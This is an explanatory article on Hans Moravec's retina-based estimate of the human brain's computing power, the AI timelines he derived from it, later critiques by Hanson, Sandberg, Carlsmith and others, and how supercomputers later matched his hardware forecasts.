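# Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power and the AI forecasts built on it

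## Moravec's argument and the dates it gave

From the 1970s on, the roboticist Hans Moravec tried to work out how much computing a machine would need to do the job of a human brain, and when people would be able to afford that much. His best-known method starts from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He took computer vision programs that do roughly what the retina does, counted the instructions they use, and multiplied by how much larger the brain is than the retina. Then he used a chart of computer prices to find the year in which a cheap machine would reach that number. *Mind Children* (1988) put the number at 10 trillion (10^13) operations per second. Ten years later, his estimate was 100 trillion (10^14). Both times, he projected that a personal computer would reach the number around 2030.

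Moravec's argument grew out of a disagreement with John McCarthy, who had founded the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. In the 1970s Moravec was writing a thesis there on a mobile robot that could see. McCarthy held that existing computers were fast enough for full intelligence and lacked only the right programs, but Moravec's work suggested that they were too slow. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, recalled that one robot's-eye picture held a million points, that just touching each point took the laboratory's computer seconds, and that matching the views from two cameras took hours. Human vision does far more every tenth of a second. He moved to Carnegie Mellon University in 1980 and kept reworking the estimate there for two decades.

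Operations per second (ops/s) is the number of elementary steps, such as additions, that a computer performs each second. Moravec usually counted in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. For his purposes an instruction is the same as an operation, so 1 MIPS is 10^6 ops/s and 100 million MIPS is 10^14 ops/s. More recent estimates use FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations per second on numbers with decimal points.

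### Four premises

Moravec never set his argument out as a list, but it comes apart into four claims:

1. The retina's job costs about 1,000 MIPS when a computer does it with efficient vision software.
2. The rest of the brain computes at about the same rate for its size as the retina does.
3. The price of computing keeps falling at something like its historical pace.
4. Once the hardware is cheap, capable software follows soon.

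Premises 1 and 2 together make up the retina extrapolation, which gives an estimate of the brain's computing power. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) called this "a risky extrapolation" that would have to serve until something better came along.

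Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, combined with the falling price of computing, gives a date only for brain-equivalent hardware, meaning a computer fast enough to do the brain's work if it had the right software. A date for human-level AI, meaning a machine that performs about as well as people across the full range of mental tasks, also requires premise 4. Moravec believed premise 4, and in *Power and Presence*, a summary of one chapter of his second book, Moravec (1998) wrote that the growth of computing power sets the pace for the arrival of intelligent machines.

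In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson pressed Moravec on this. Moravec conceded that if a few researchers got 100 trillion ops/s overnight, other bottlenecks would appear, but he thought that under the circumstances of the time computer power was "the pacing factor for AI". He offered Hanson a toy model in which a thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS workstation, the cost of computing halves every year, and human performance takes 100 million MIPS. The researchers succeed in year 20, when the ordinary workstation reaches 100 million MIPS. Software arrives without delay in this model, but Moravec allowed more time in his published forecasts, as the dates below show.

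### How the estimate changed

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, wrote a short history of his own numbers. The table follows his account.

| Version | Brain estimate | Basis | Machine and price | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early to mid 1970s | about 10^12 ops/s | switching events in the brain, compared with computer circuits | a million linked microprocessors, a few billion dollars | about ten years off, given an effort like the Apollo programme |
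| *Mind Children* (1988) | 10^13 ops/s | retina, scaled up by number of neurons | a $10,000 computer | about 2020 or 2030 |
| The 1998 paper and *Robot* | 10^14 ops/s | retina, scaled up by volume | a $1,000 personal computer | about 2030 |

Moravec made another forecast between those in the first two rows. By the end of the 1970s he could see that nobody was going to fund an Apollo programme for AI, and he proposed instead that a supercomputer could have the necessary power in about twenty years if people tried as hard as the weapons laboratories did.

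The memoir matches the early record on the brain's computing power but differs slightly on cost. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to switch once a millisecond, which gives 40 trillion bits per second. By a similar measure he rated the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, at about 8.5 million bits per second, and he rounded the ratio to a million. A PDP-10 ran about a million instructions per second, so a million of them would provide the 10^12 ops/s he later remembered.

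The price in the essay is a good deal lower than a few billion dollars. Moravec reckoned that $1,000 already bought a machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so a million of them would have cost a billion dollars at the time. But he expected computing to get a hundred times cheaper over the next five years and ten times cheaper over the five after that. By the end of the decade, he thought, a million dollars would be enough. (Even the ordinary trend he was working from was steep. By his figures the price of a transistor had been dropping tenfold every five years.)

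Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold at each revision, while his date moved from the 1980s to around 2000 and then to around 2030. The date then stayed there, even though the 1998 target was ten times higher than the 1988 one and the budget, by his account, was ten times smaller. Because the computing that a dollar buys grows exponentially, a large error about the brain can lead to only a small error in the hardware date. If that computing doubles every year, a tenfold error moves the date by a little over three years. If it doubles every two years, the date moves by between six and seven. Moravec describes this effect in his preface, where he says that the problem had turned out slightly harder and that faster growth in computer power had made up part of the difference.

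### The chart of MIPS per $1,000

Moravec based the price curve on data he collected for about 150 machines, from the mechanical calculators of 1900 to the computers of 1997. He worked out how many MIPS $1,000 would buy for each machine and plotted the results by year on a logarithmic scale. Steady exponential growth would make a straight line on this plot, but his points curve upward because growth sped up. By 1940, mechanical and electromechanical calculators had become about a thousand times better than hand calculation, and between 1940 and 1980 the computing available at a given cost rose a millionfold. Moravec put the doubling time at two years from the 1950s through the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s, and 12 months by the late 1990s. Shortening the doubling time from two years to one cuts the time needed for a thousandfold increase from twenty years to ten.

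Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist who commented on the 1998 paper alongside Hanson, objected that a machine's MIPS rating depends on the benchmark and on the design of the processor. Moravec replied that he rated recent machines with several benchmark suites, which usually agreed to better than a factor of two. That is accurate enough for a chart that covers many factors of ten. Sandberg himself expected the choice of measure to matter less with estimates this rough.

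Personal computers in 1997 delivered a bit over 100 MIPS, so reaching 100 million MIPS required about a millionfold increase, or twenty doublings. (This ignores the fact that they cost rather more than $1,000.) Twenty doublings would take until 2017 at one a year, 2027 at one every 18 months, and 2037 at one every two years. In the 1998 paper, Moravec said the hardware would appear in the 2020s and reach home computers before 2030, so he was not relying on the fastest pace he had observed. He also knew that engineers were predicting an end to the trend. He pointed out that they had predicted one in the mid-1970s too, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, and that the industry had then sped up.

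Moravec based his forecast on a $1,000 computer for economic reasons. He estimated that the largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of his figure for the brain, and he expected their successors to pass that figure within a decade. But those machines cost tens of millions of dollars. He saw no reason to use one to imitate a single human when millions of people were available to hire and physicists needed the machines for simulations that nothing cheaper could run. He argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, "say when their 'brains' cost about $1,000". This condition, which doesn't depend on neuroscience, delays the forecast by roughly twenty years.

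Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on the future of technology, did more than anyone to make this sort of chart famous. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he plotted calculations per second per $1,000 across the twentieth century and sorted the machines into five successive technologies: electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moravec had used the chart to find one crossing point, around 2030, but Kurzweil used it as evidence for a law that when one technology reaches its limits, another takes over and the curve continues. He extended the curve through the twenty-first century, past the power of one human brain (for which he used a higher figure than Moravec's) to that of all human brains together. He also reprinted Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* on his website.

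### Dates for hardware, dates for robots

Moravec gave a second, later set of dates for machines that would behave intelligently. He expected robots to retrace the evolution of animal minds in four generations of about a decade each. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) predicted robots with the brainpower of a reptile and fixed programs from 2000 to 2010, robots that learn by something like reward and punishment from 2010 to 2020, robots that rehearse their tasks in an internal simulation of the world from 2020 to 2030, and robots that reason from 2030 to 2040. He thought their descendants could replace people in every essential task after 2050.

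By the end of the 1990s Moravec had moved his date for the first generation back by about ten years and had hardly changed his date for the last. In *Robot* (1999) he predicted human levels of intelligence by 2040 and machines that surpass us by 2050. *Rise of the Robots*, his Scientific American article from the same year, predicts lizard-like robots doing simple chores by 2010 and a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040. The line under the headline gives 2050 as the year when robot brains start to rival ours, which is probably why people often quote 2050 as his forecast. In the 1998 paper he compared advancing computers to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the lowlands and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. He expected the flood to reach the peaks in another half century, or about 2048.

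That leaves ten to twenty years between the cheap hardware and the thinking machine. Engineering accounts for part of this gap. Moravec told Hanson that perfecting bigger AI systems would take much more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet done, and he was counting on a commercial robot industry, which did not exist, to pay for it. In the 1991 essay he wrote that good simulators of the everyday world would need a large community of patient researchers. One can read "soon" in premise 4 as ten to twenty years.

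The rest of the gap arises because Moravec's robot dates assume that computing gets cheaper more slowly. He gave each generation of robot a date and an amount of computing power: 5,000 MIPS for the lizard, 100,000 for a mouse, 5 million for a monkey and 100 million for a human. Going from 5,000 MIPS in 2010 to 100 million in 2040 is a factor of 20,000 in thirty years, or about one doubling every two years. This matches the pace of the 1950s to 1970s and is well short of the yearly doubling he was reporting in the same articles. He doesn't explain the choice. It may be caution, or an allowance for robots having to carry smaller and cheaper computers than desktop machines. In the preface he called his time scale "probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run". The short-run forecast was the first to slip, with the lizard-like universal robot moving from 2010 to 2020 in the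 slides for his talk *Robots*.

### What he predicted in 1988

*Mind Children*, the earlier of the two books, is disputed, and the dispute matters because critics use the book as a standard example of a failed AI forecast. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2021), a long dialogue that argues against predicting when AI will arrive from facts about the brain, opens in 1988 with an imaginary Moravec who predicts strong AI (an older name for human-level AI) "in 2010 or thereabouts". He reasons that the brain runs at 10^13 ops/s and that supercomputers will reach that speed by about 2010, so strong AI should arrive at about that time.

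Several readers objected in the comments under Yudkowsky's post. The pseudonymous writer gwern cited Moravec's 1998 paper, which promised only that cheap hardware would arrive in the 2020s and treated it as something researchers need before the real work can start. Yudkowsky replied that by 1998 Moravec might have been revising an argument that looked worse after ten more years. His reply is reasonable insofar as a 1998 paper can't settle what Moravec meant in 1988.

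Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, quoted the sentence from the book that seems to lie behind the 2010 date. "If this rate of improvement were to continue into the next century", Moravec wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would have the 10 trillion ops/s needed for a humanlike computer before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would have them by 2030. Both dates are about hardware, and the second follows from the first if the price of computing halves every 18 months, which is a ten-thousandfold fall over twenty years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI forecasting, also went through the book. He found forecasts of human-equivalent computing power in a personal computer in forty years and machines that surpass people in every important way within fifty, but no more precise or earlier date for intelligence. The book's opening line, which Kirkus Reviews (1988) quoted, fits with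 this: "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years", that is, by 2038.

In both the 1998 preface and his 2004 account, Moravec misremembered the book's machine as a $10,000 computer. The price in the sentence Christiano quoted is $1,000. The discrepancy makes little difference to the forecast, because at the book's rate of improvement $10,000 would buy the same power only about five years sooner, around 2025, which is within the "2020 or 2030" range he remembered.

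Yudkowsky misreports the date Moravec forecast. Moravec was also unlikely to have forecast Yudkowsky's date, because by the mid-1980s he had stopped expecting anyone to give AI researchers a supercomputer. The complaint would apply much better to his essays of the 1970s, when he did tie human equivalence to one enormous machine and thought it could happen within ten or twenty years. Christiano allows that the text of *Mind Children* reads as though large effects from AI might come anywhere between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars. Yudkowsky's reasoning also has some merit. If software closely follows hardware, then the first machine to reach 10^13 ops/s is the natural place to expect strong AI, whatever it costs. Moravec's date is as late as 2030 only because he assumed that nobody would spend $10 million on the attempt.

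## How the retina was scaled up to a whole brain

Moravec chose the retina partly because neuroscientists understood it better than almost any other piece of nervous tissue. A human retina has about 100 million neurons. Light-sensitive cells feed layers of connecting cells, which feed about a million ganglion cells, and the long fibres of the ganglion cells bundle together to form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell responds to differences in light, over space or over time, in one small patch of the image. Moravec therefore treated the retina's output as a million detections of edges or movement. In the 1998 paper, Moravec costed the work like this:

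1. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection, so a million detections take 10^8 instructions.
2. The retina handles about ten images a second, so matching it takes 10^9 ops/s, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. Multiplying by 100,000, his ratio of brain to retina, gives the 10^14 ops/s (100 million MIPS) of his 1998 estimate.

The 100 instructions come from Moravec's own experience with robot vision. The figure of ten images a second is less certain. It is roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate pictures, but Moravec conceded in *Mind Children* that people can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. Joseph Carlsmith (2020) pointed this out in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Ralph Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, made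 a similar calculation with 100 updates a second and got 10^10 ops/s for the retina. So Moravec's figure for the retina could be five or ten times too low even if the retina only detected edges and movement.

### How much larger is the brain?

The step from retina to brain leaves much more room for error. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and the retina 10^8, so scaling by neuron count gives a ratio of 1,000 and an estimate of 10^12 ops/s for the brain. Moravec's 1988 estimate of 10^13 ops/s implies a ratio of 10,000. He later recalled scaling by neurons, but a simple count would have given him the lower figure. He probably made some allowance for size, since he wrote in the book that the retina's neurons are "smaller and more tightly packed than average".

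By 1998 he had switched entirely to scaling by volume. In his replies to the commentaries by Hanson and Sandberg, he explained that two small neurons use as much energy and material as one neuron twice the size, so evolution could just as easily produce either. He expected evolution to maximise the useful computation in a given volume of tissue, regardless of the number of cells. One neuron with ten thousand synapses (the connections between neurons) might do as much computation as fifty small ones.

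The argument is reasonable, but the volumes are wrong. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. At those upper limits its volume is 0.05 cubic centimetres, and a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is 30,000 times as large. For the ratio to be 100,000, the retina's volume would have to be 0.015 cubic centimetres.

Real retinas are much larger than that. Carlsmith cites the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who gives an area of 2,500 square millimetres and an average thickness of 160 micrometres. These make 0.4 cubic centimetres and a ratio of about 4,000. Sarpeshkar's area is surely too high for one eye, though. A human eyeball is about 24 millimetres across, so its entire surface is only about 1,800 square millimetres, and the retina lines around two thirds of it. With 1,200 square millimetres and the same thickness, the ratio is about 8,000. Either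 way, Moravec made the area more than ten times too small. (In a later article he gave the retina a mass of 0.02 grams, which has the same problem.)

With a ratio between 4,000 and 8,000, Moravec's method gives an estimate of 4 to 8 trillion ops/s for the brain, slightly below his 1988 figure. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the hardware would arrive five to seven years earlier than he predicted.

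The brain and retina can be compared by energy use or synapse count as well as by volume or neuron count. Carlsmith gets a ratio of about 4,000 from energy use. From synapses he gets between 100,000 and a million, because Sarpeshkar lists about a billion of them in the retina and the brain has 10^14 to 10^15. Someone who thinks computing power scales with synapses can therefore keep Moravec's ratio, but for a different reason. Depending on the measure, Moravec's figure for the retina implies 10^12 to 10^15 ops/s for the brain.

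### Deep Blue and the byte per synapse

Moravec offered two other calculations that fit his estimate. One uses Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Moravec reckoned that its specialised chips processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain at one-thirtieth efficiency on a problem as strange as chess, and he took the near-even match as support for his estimate.

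This is weak support, because nobody measured the one-thirtieth figure. Moravec got it by dividing one estimate by the other. If the brain did 10^13 ops/s, Kasparov's efficiency would have to be about a third, and if it did 10^16, about one part in 3,000. Either would be hard to call implausible. Carlsmith also doubts that we can learn much about the neural resources a person uses on a board game from the computing a machine needs for it, since evolution did not optimise the brain for board games. Moravec gave the same retina calculation without the chess in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), an online preview of the matching book chapter.

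The other calculation starts from memory. Moravec assumed that each synapse stores about one byte, so the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold 100 million megabytes. He observed that throughout the history of computing, machines had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed. By that rule, a brain with 100 million megabytes should run at 100 million MIPS.

This check does not depend on the size of the retina, which makes it better than the comparison with Deep Blue. Sandberg agreed that a byte per synapse fits what modellers have found. But the rule linking memory to speed reflects what computer users wanted. Moravec explained that one megabyte per MIPS lets a machine run through its whole memory in about a second, which is a comfortable interval for people. He added that video processors and security cameras depart from the rule in opposite directions.

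AI chips have since departed much further from the rule. The V100, a graphics processor that Carlsmith uses as a benchmark, does about 10^14 FLOP/s, the speed Moravec estimated for a whole brain, but it has 3 × 10^10 bytes of memory, about 3,000 times less than the rule requires. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, the announcement of a survey of attempts to simulate brains, reports that the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain are now memory capacity and the speed of the links between chips, and no longer raw processing power.

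### Is the retina typical?

Sandberg's more serious complaint in 1998 was that the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. The retina is highly optimised and stereotyped, and it has to be flat to work, which increases the distances between its cells. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network and could have significantly more computing power. Sandberg also scaled by number of neurons instead of volume, because the two tissues differ in structure.

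Sandberg put the brain at 10^11 to 10^12 neurons, which makes it 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than the retina instead of 100,000 times. That smaller ratio lowers the estimate to 1 to 10 million MIPS, so Moravec's figure of 100 million would be ten to a hundred times too large. Sandberg mistakenly concluded that it might be ten or a hundred times too small, and Moravec didn't mention the error in his reply. Sandberg's upper neuron count is also too high. Carlsmith cites a measurement of about 86 billion.

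Sandberg had a separate argument for a higher number. He grouped the 30 billion cells of the cortex into roughly 10^8 columns of about a hundred neurons, assumed that each column connects to about 1% of the others, and got 10^14 links. If each link carries 100 spikes (nerve impulses) a second and each spike takes one instruction, the cortex needs 10^16 ops/s, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

Moravec granted that the retina is untypical and said he would use some other structure if he had convincing computational analogues for one. He thought this could bias his estimate in either direction. Because vision is so important and the retina has to be thin and transparent, evolution may have packed more computing into it than into ordinary brain tissue, which would make the estimate too high. But tissue that doesn't have to be transparent gives evolution more freedom to find good designs, which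 would make it too low. He wrote that what counts is the final computation, "not the fuss in doing it", and he rejected spike counts as a measure of computation because the useful result of a given number of spikes depends so heavily on how the circuit is built.

Several retina specialists Carlsmith interviewed were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina. One of them, Markus Meister, told him that the retina isn't particularly simplistic compared with other neural circuits and probably has a hundred different cell types. But retinal circuits have fewer connections and less feedback than the cortex, and they probably change less with experience. Carlsmith considers this last difference especially important, and Moravec's 1,000 MIPS includes nothing for learning.

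### What it costs to model a retinal cell

Moravec's first premise, that 1,000 MIPS is enough to do the retina's work, is also open to question. Neuroscientists have found that, besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates the position of moving objects, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adapts to the level of light and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another.

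Researchers have also trained neural networks to predict the activity of ganglion cells, and Carlsmith estimated the computing needs of two. A 2019 network by Maheswaranathan and colleagues predicts how salamander cells respond to natural scenes. Its predictions correlate with the real responses at above 0.7, compared with a reliability of 0.8 for the retina itself. If one network serves 2,500 cells, it needs about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. A 2017 network by Batty and colleagues captures about 80% of the explainable variation in the responses of primate cells. Carlsmith estimates that it needs about 10^8 FLOP/s per cell, whereas Moravec had allowed 1,000.

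A million ganglion cells would need 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s, depending on the model. The higher figure, for the retina alone, is as much as Moravec estimated for the whole brain. Carlsmith multiplies these figures by brain-to-retina size ratios from 1,000 to a million and gets 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain.

He treats this range as only weak evidence for a high figure, with good reason. Nobody has shown that the networks need to be as large as they are, and it isn't clear how much of a network the cells in a full-sized retina could share. The networks also predict a cell's train of spikes, whereas Moravec wanted only to detect edges and movement. A comparison with ordinary computer vision suggests that this difference matters. The salamander network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to handle a black and white image of 50 by 50 pixels. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, can process ten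 much larger colour images a second with about 10^10 FLOP/s, and it names the object in each picture as well as finding the edges.

Carlsmith calls this way of scaling up from one part of the brain the "functional method". He also tried it on the visual cortex, using image classifiers. He had to assume how much of the cortex a classifier could replace, which he compares to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?", and how far it fell short of human vision. Depending on these assumptions, his estimates ranged from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

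Carlsmith puts more weight on the mechanistic method, which counts the brain's neurons, synapses and signals and estimates the computation needed to model them. He estimates that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes a second. He allows 1 FLOP per spike for a simple model and up to 100 to cover learning and other complications, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He trusts the functional method less because it depends on how much computation is needed to fully replicate a function and how closely the rest of the brain resembles the part that performs it, and he has little confidence about either.

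Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. This is ten times Moravec's figure, a difference of three to seven years on the price chart. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%, based partly on the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit. A brain running on 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second, and several but not all of the experts he consulted thought that one FLOP per erased bit would be more than enough.

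### Why the estimates differ so much

Moravec's figure is low compared with other published estimates. The table includes several of these, among them Kurzweil's and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. The last five rows come from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation (copying a brain into software), published by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Method |
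|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | cost of the retina's job, scaled up by volume |
| Merkle, 1989, retina | 10^12 to 10^14 | cost of the retina's job, scaled up by neuron count |
| Merkle, 1989, energy | at most 2 × 10^15 | the brain's power divided by the energy of a nerve impulse |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | 10^14 connections, 200 calculations a second each |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^17 | 10^11 neurons, 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second, 5 bits per signal |
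| Carlsmith, 2020, mechanistic | 10^13 to 10^17 | spikes arriving at synapses, 1 to 100 FLOP each |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2008 | 10^15 | simulate populations of neurons |
| same | 10^18 | simulate individual spiking neurons |
| same | 10^22 | simulate electrical activity inside each neuron |
| same | 10^25 | add the chemistry of metabolism |
| same | 10^43 | simulate single molecules |

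Unlike the other estimates, Merkle's energy limit starts from the brain's power supply. He assumed that 10 watts are available for computing, and he calculated that moving a nerve impulse one millimetre along an insulated fibre takes 5 × 10^-15 joules. All the brain's impulses together can then travel at most 2 × 10^15 millimetres a second. To convert distance into operations, he noted that people recognise an image in about a tenth of a second. In that time a signal can cross at most 100 synapses and travels about 100 millimetres, which gives one synapse per millimetre. Merkle concluded that the brain's raw power lies between 10^13 and 10^16 ops/s. His retina estimate agrees with Moravec's, but it is hardly independent, since he cites *Mind Children* and thanks Moravec for his comments.

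Kurzweil and Bostrom got high figures largely by assuming that neurons fire very often. Carlsmith doubts that the average rate is near 100 spikes a second. At one spike a second, the top of Carlsmith's range, Kurzweil's estimate falls to 10^14, the same as Moravec's, and Bostrom's falls to about 2.5 × 10^15.

Much of the remaining spread arises because people were estimating different things. Moravec wanted to match the brain's performance. His figure allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second, which he said was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, since one can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in that time. He had in mind efficient programs that imitate the combined work of about a thousand neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom were estimating the computing needed to simulate the brain's parts, which depends on how small the parts are. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance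 in FLOPS*, a summary of such estimates, participants in the workshop behind the roadmap found the levels of detail requiring 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s the most plausible. Any of these figures for a simulation is compatible with Moravec's 10^14 for a machine that only performs as well as the brain. Even with exponential growth, the choice greatly changes the forecast date. On the faster of the roadmap's price trends, a million dollars would buy enough computing to simulate populations of neurons in 2008, but not enough to simulate single molecules until 2111.

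Carlsmith uses the V100 chip to show how far apart the two goals can be. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one operation for each of its 20 billion transistors at every tick of its clock. They would get 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s for a chip that does 10^14, which is 200,000 times too many. Detailed models of neurons may lead to overestimates in the same way. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed model of one cortical neuron, and the network needed about 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, that would be 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives the result little weight on its own, since a smaller network might do as well.

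Newer work hasn't settled the matter. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calls the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because researchers don't yet know how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) used Carlsmith's 10^15 as the figure for one human mind when estimating how many digital minds there could be.

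## Whether computing power sets the pace of AI

Moravec's evidence for premise 4, that capable software soon follows cheap hardware, came mostly from machine vision, his own field. In the 1998 paper, Moravec set out what a vision program could do at each level of computing power:

| Computing power | Ability |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | track a white line or a white spot |
| 10 MIPS | follow complex grey patches, as smart bombs and early self-driving vans did |
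| 100 MIPS | follow roads |
| 1,000 MIPS | sense the surroundings coarsely in three dimensions |
| 10,000 MIPS | find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

The last row is an extrapolation. Programs could already find objects in clutter, but they took about an hour on a 10-MIPS machine, and a computer a thousand times faster would need a few seconds. The other rows are rough too. Moravec based his 100-MIPS figure for road-following on long trips by Navlab, Carnegie Mellon's series of self-driving vehicles. Yet in his Scientific American article he wrote that the Navlab that crossed the United States in 1995, steering itself more than 95% of the way, used a 25-MIPS laptop.

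### The thirty-year standstill

Moravec used the same idea to explain why AI had disappointed people for so long. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but by his account the typical AI program had about 1 MIPS throughout, because AI laboratories bought cheaper computers as prices fell. In the 1950s they had some of the largest machines in existence. By the early 1980s they were buying $100,000 Vaxes, and a few years later $10,000 workstations, all of which ran at about 1 MIPS. By 1990 a $1,000 personal computer was as fast, and laboratories had no reason to buy anything cheaper. The power available to each program then began doubling every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs started to read text and recognise speech, and robots that could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s were driving across the country.

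Moravec uses chess as a comparison. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs improved steadily through the decades when the rest of AI was stuck. That fits his account, but chess is unusually well suited to fast hardware because a program can use the extra speed to look further ahead. It is hard to know whether a supercomputer would have helped a translation program as much in 1975.

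People kept having new ideas during the standstill in hardware. Back-propagation, the method still used to train neural networks, became popular in 1986. Researchers needed much faster computers to show what it could do, which is more or less what Moravec would have expected.

### Whose computer, and whose knowledge?

Hanson asked whose computer sets the pace of AI. If it is the typical researcher's, funders could speed AI up by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it is the best computer any AI researcher has, Moravec needed to show that nobody in the field had a fast one before 1990. Hanson thought some had used Connection Machines, supercomputers built from thousands of small processors.

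In 1992 Moravec spent a sabbatical fitting his robot-mapping program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, because the processors were slow to communicate, while the workstation on his desk ran at 20 MIPS. As for firing researchers so that the rest would have more computing, he calculated that giving 1% of AI sites all the equipment would put them about seven years ahead, but he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that by Moravec's reasoning this would still be a good trade, since each remaining researcher would have ten times as much computing as before.

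In Moravec's toy model, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations succeed in year 20. He then considered spending the workstation money on $10 million supercomputers for just ten researchers, which would make the hardware ready in year 14. He didn't count the other 990 salaries, which would gain about one more year if they were also spent on computers. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, because discoveries depend partly on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

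That is sensible as a point about research, but it weakens his case, because if the number of people trying things matters so much, computing power is only one of the things that set the pace. Hanson replied that the model needed to include how many trials AI requires and how the rate of successful ones depends on both researchers and machines. Moravec never supplied this. His model can't serve as evidence for premise 4 anyway, because it rests on the assumption that software arrives without delay.

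Hanson also objected to the selection of fields. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because these looked limited by computing power. They chose problems they thought were limited by knowledge, where a program needs to know many facts and faster machines might not help. Moravec answered that human intuition takes both teraops (trillions of operations per second) and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether he would grant that this knowledge might not accumulate as fast as hardware improves, and Moravec didn't say.

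Moravec's own paper contained a better answer. As computers passed 100 MIPS, programs began to learn from examples what programmers had previously written by hand. Sphinx II, a Carnegie Mellon speech recogniser from 1992, learned its words from hundreds of hours of recordings. Faster hardware therefore helps a program acquire knowledge, provided that examples are available. The knowledge problem proved less difficult than Hanson's researchers had feared, largely because there was plenty of text for training today's language models.

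### Speed as a necessary condition

Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence at Nicholas Copernicus University in Poland, was surprised that Moravec emphasized speed so much. Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, but not much had come of it. Duch called speed "just one necessary condition" and listed problems that it would not solve alone, such as representing complex knowledge, building up common sense, and handling time and space.

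Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A human brain is only about a thousand times larger than a mouse's, while AI researchers had been working with computers a hundred million times too weak. This is a good argument that speed is necessary, which Duch had already granted, but it doesn't show that speed is enough. An elephant's brain is about three times the size of ours, so by Moravec's scaling by volume it has more computing power than we do, yet elephants don't have human intelligence.

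Moravec also replied that evolution had reached intelligence through small steps, each useful in itself, and that engineers could follow the same path, occasionally looking to biology for answers. If he was right, a path exists, but a forecast depends on how fast people can follow it.

### When the supercomputers arrived

The hardware forecasts are much easier to check. TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the fastest supercomputers, ranks machines by their measured speed on a standard arithmetic problem. According to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004*, Japan's Earth Simulator entered the list in June 2002 at 3.6 × 10^13 ops/s, so supercomputers had passed the *Mind Children* estimate by then. They arguably passed it slightly earlier, because the previous leader, ASCI White, had a theoretical peak of 1.2 × 10^13 (TOP500, 2003), although its measured speed was only about 7 × 10^12.

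Moravec had forecast that a $10 million machine would reach 10^13 ops/s before 2010. The Earth Simulator cost far more, at 60 billion yen, so the better test of his forecast is a cluster of 1,100 Apple computers at Virginia Tech. Moravec wrote that the cluster cost about $6 million and passed 10^13 ops/s in 2004. But it was already in the November 2003 TOP500 list at 1.03 × 10^13, more than six years before 2010. TOP500 (2003) described it as the third system ever to pass 10^13.

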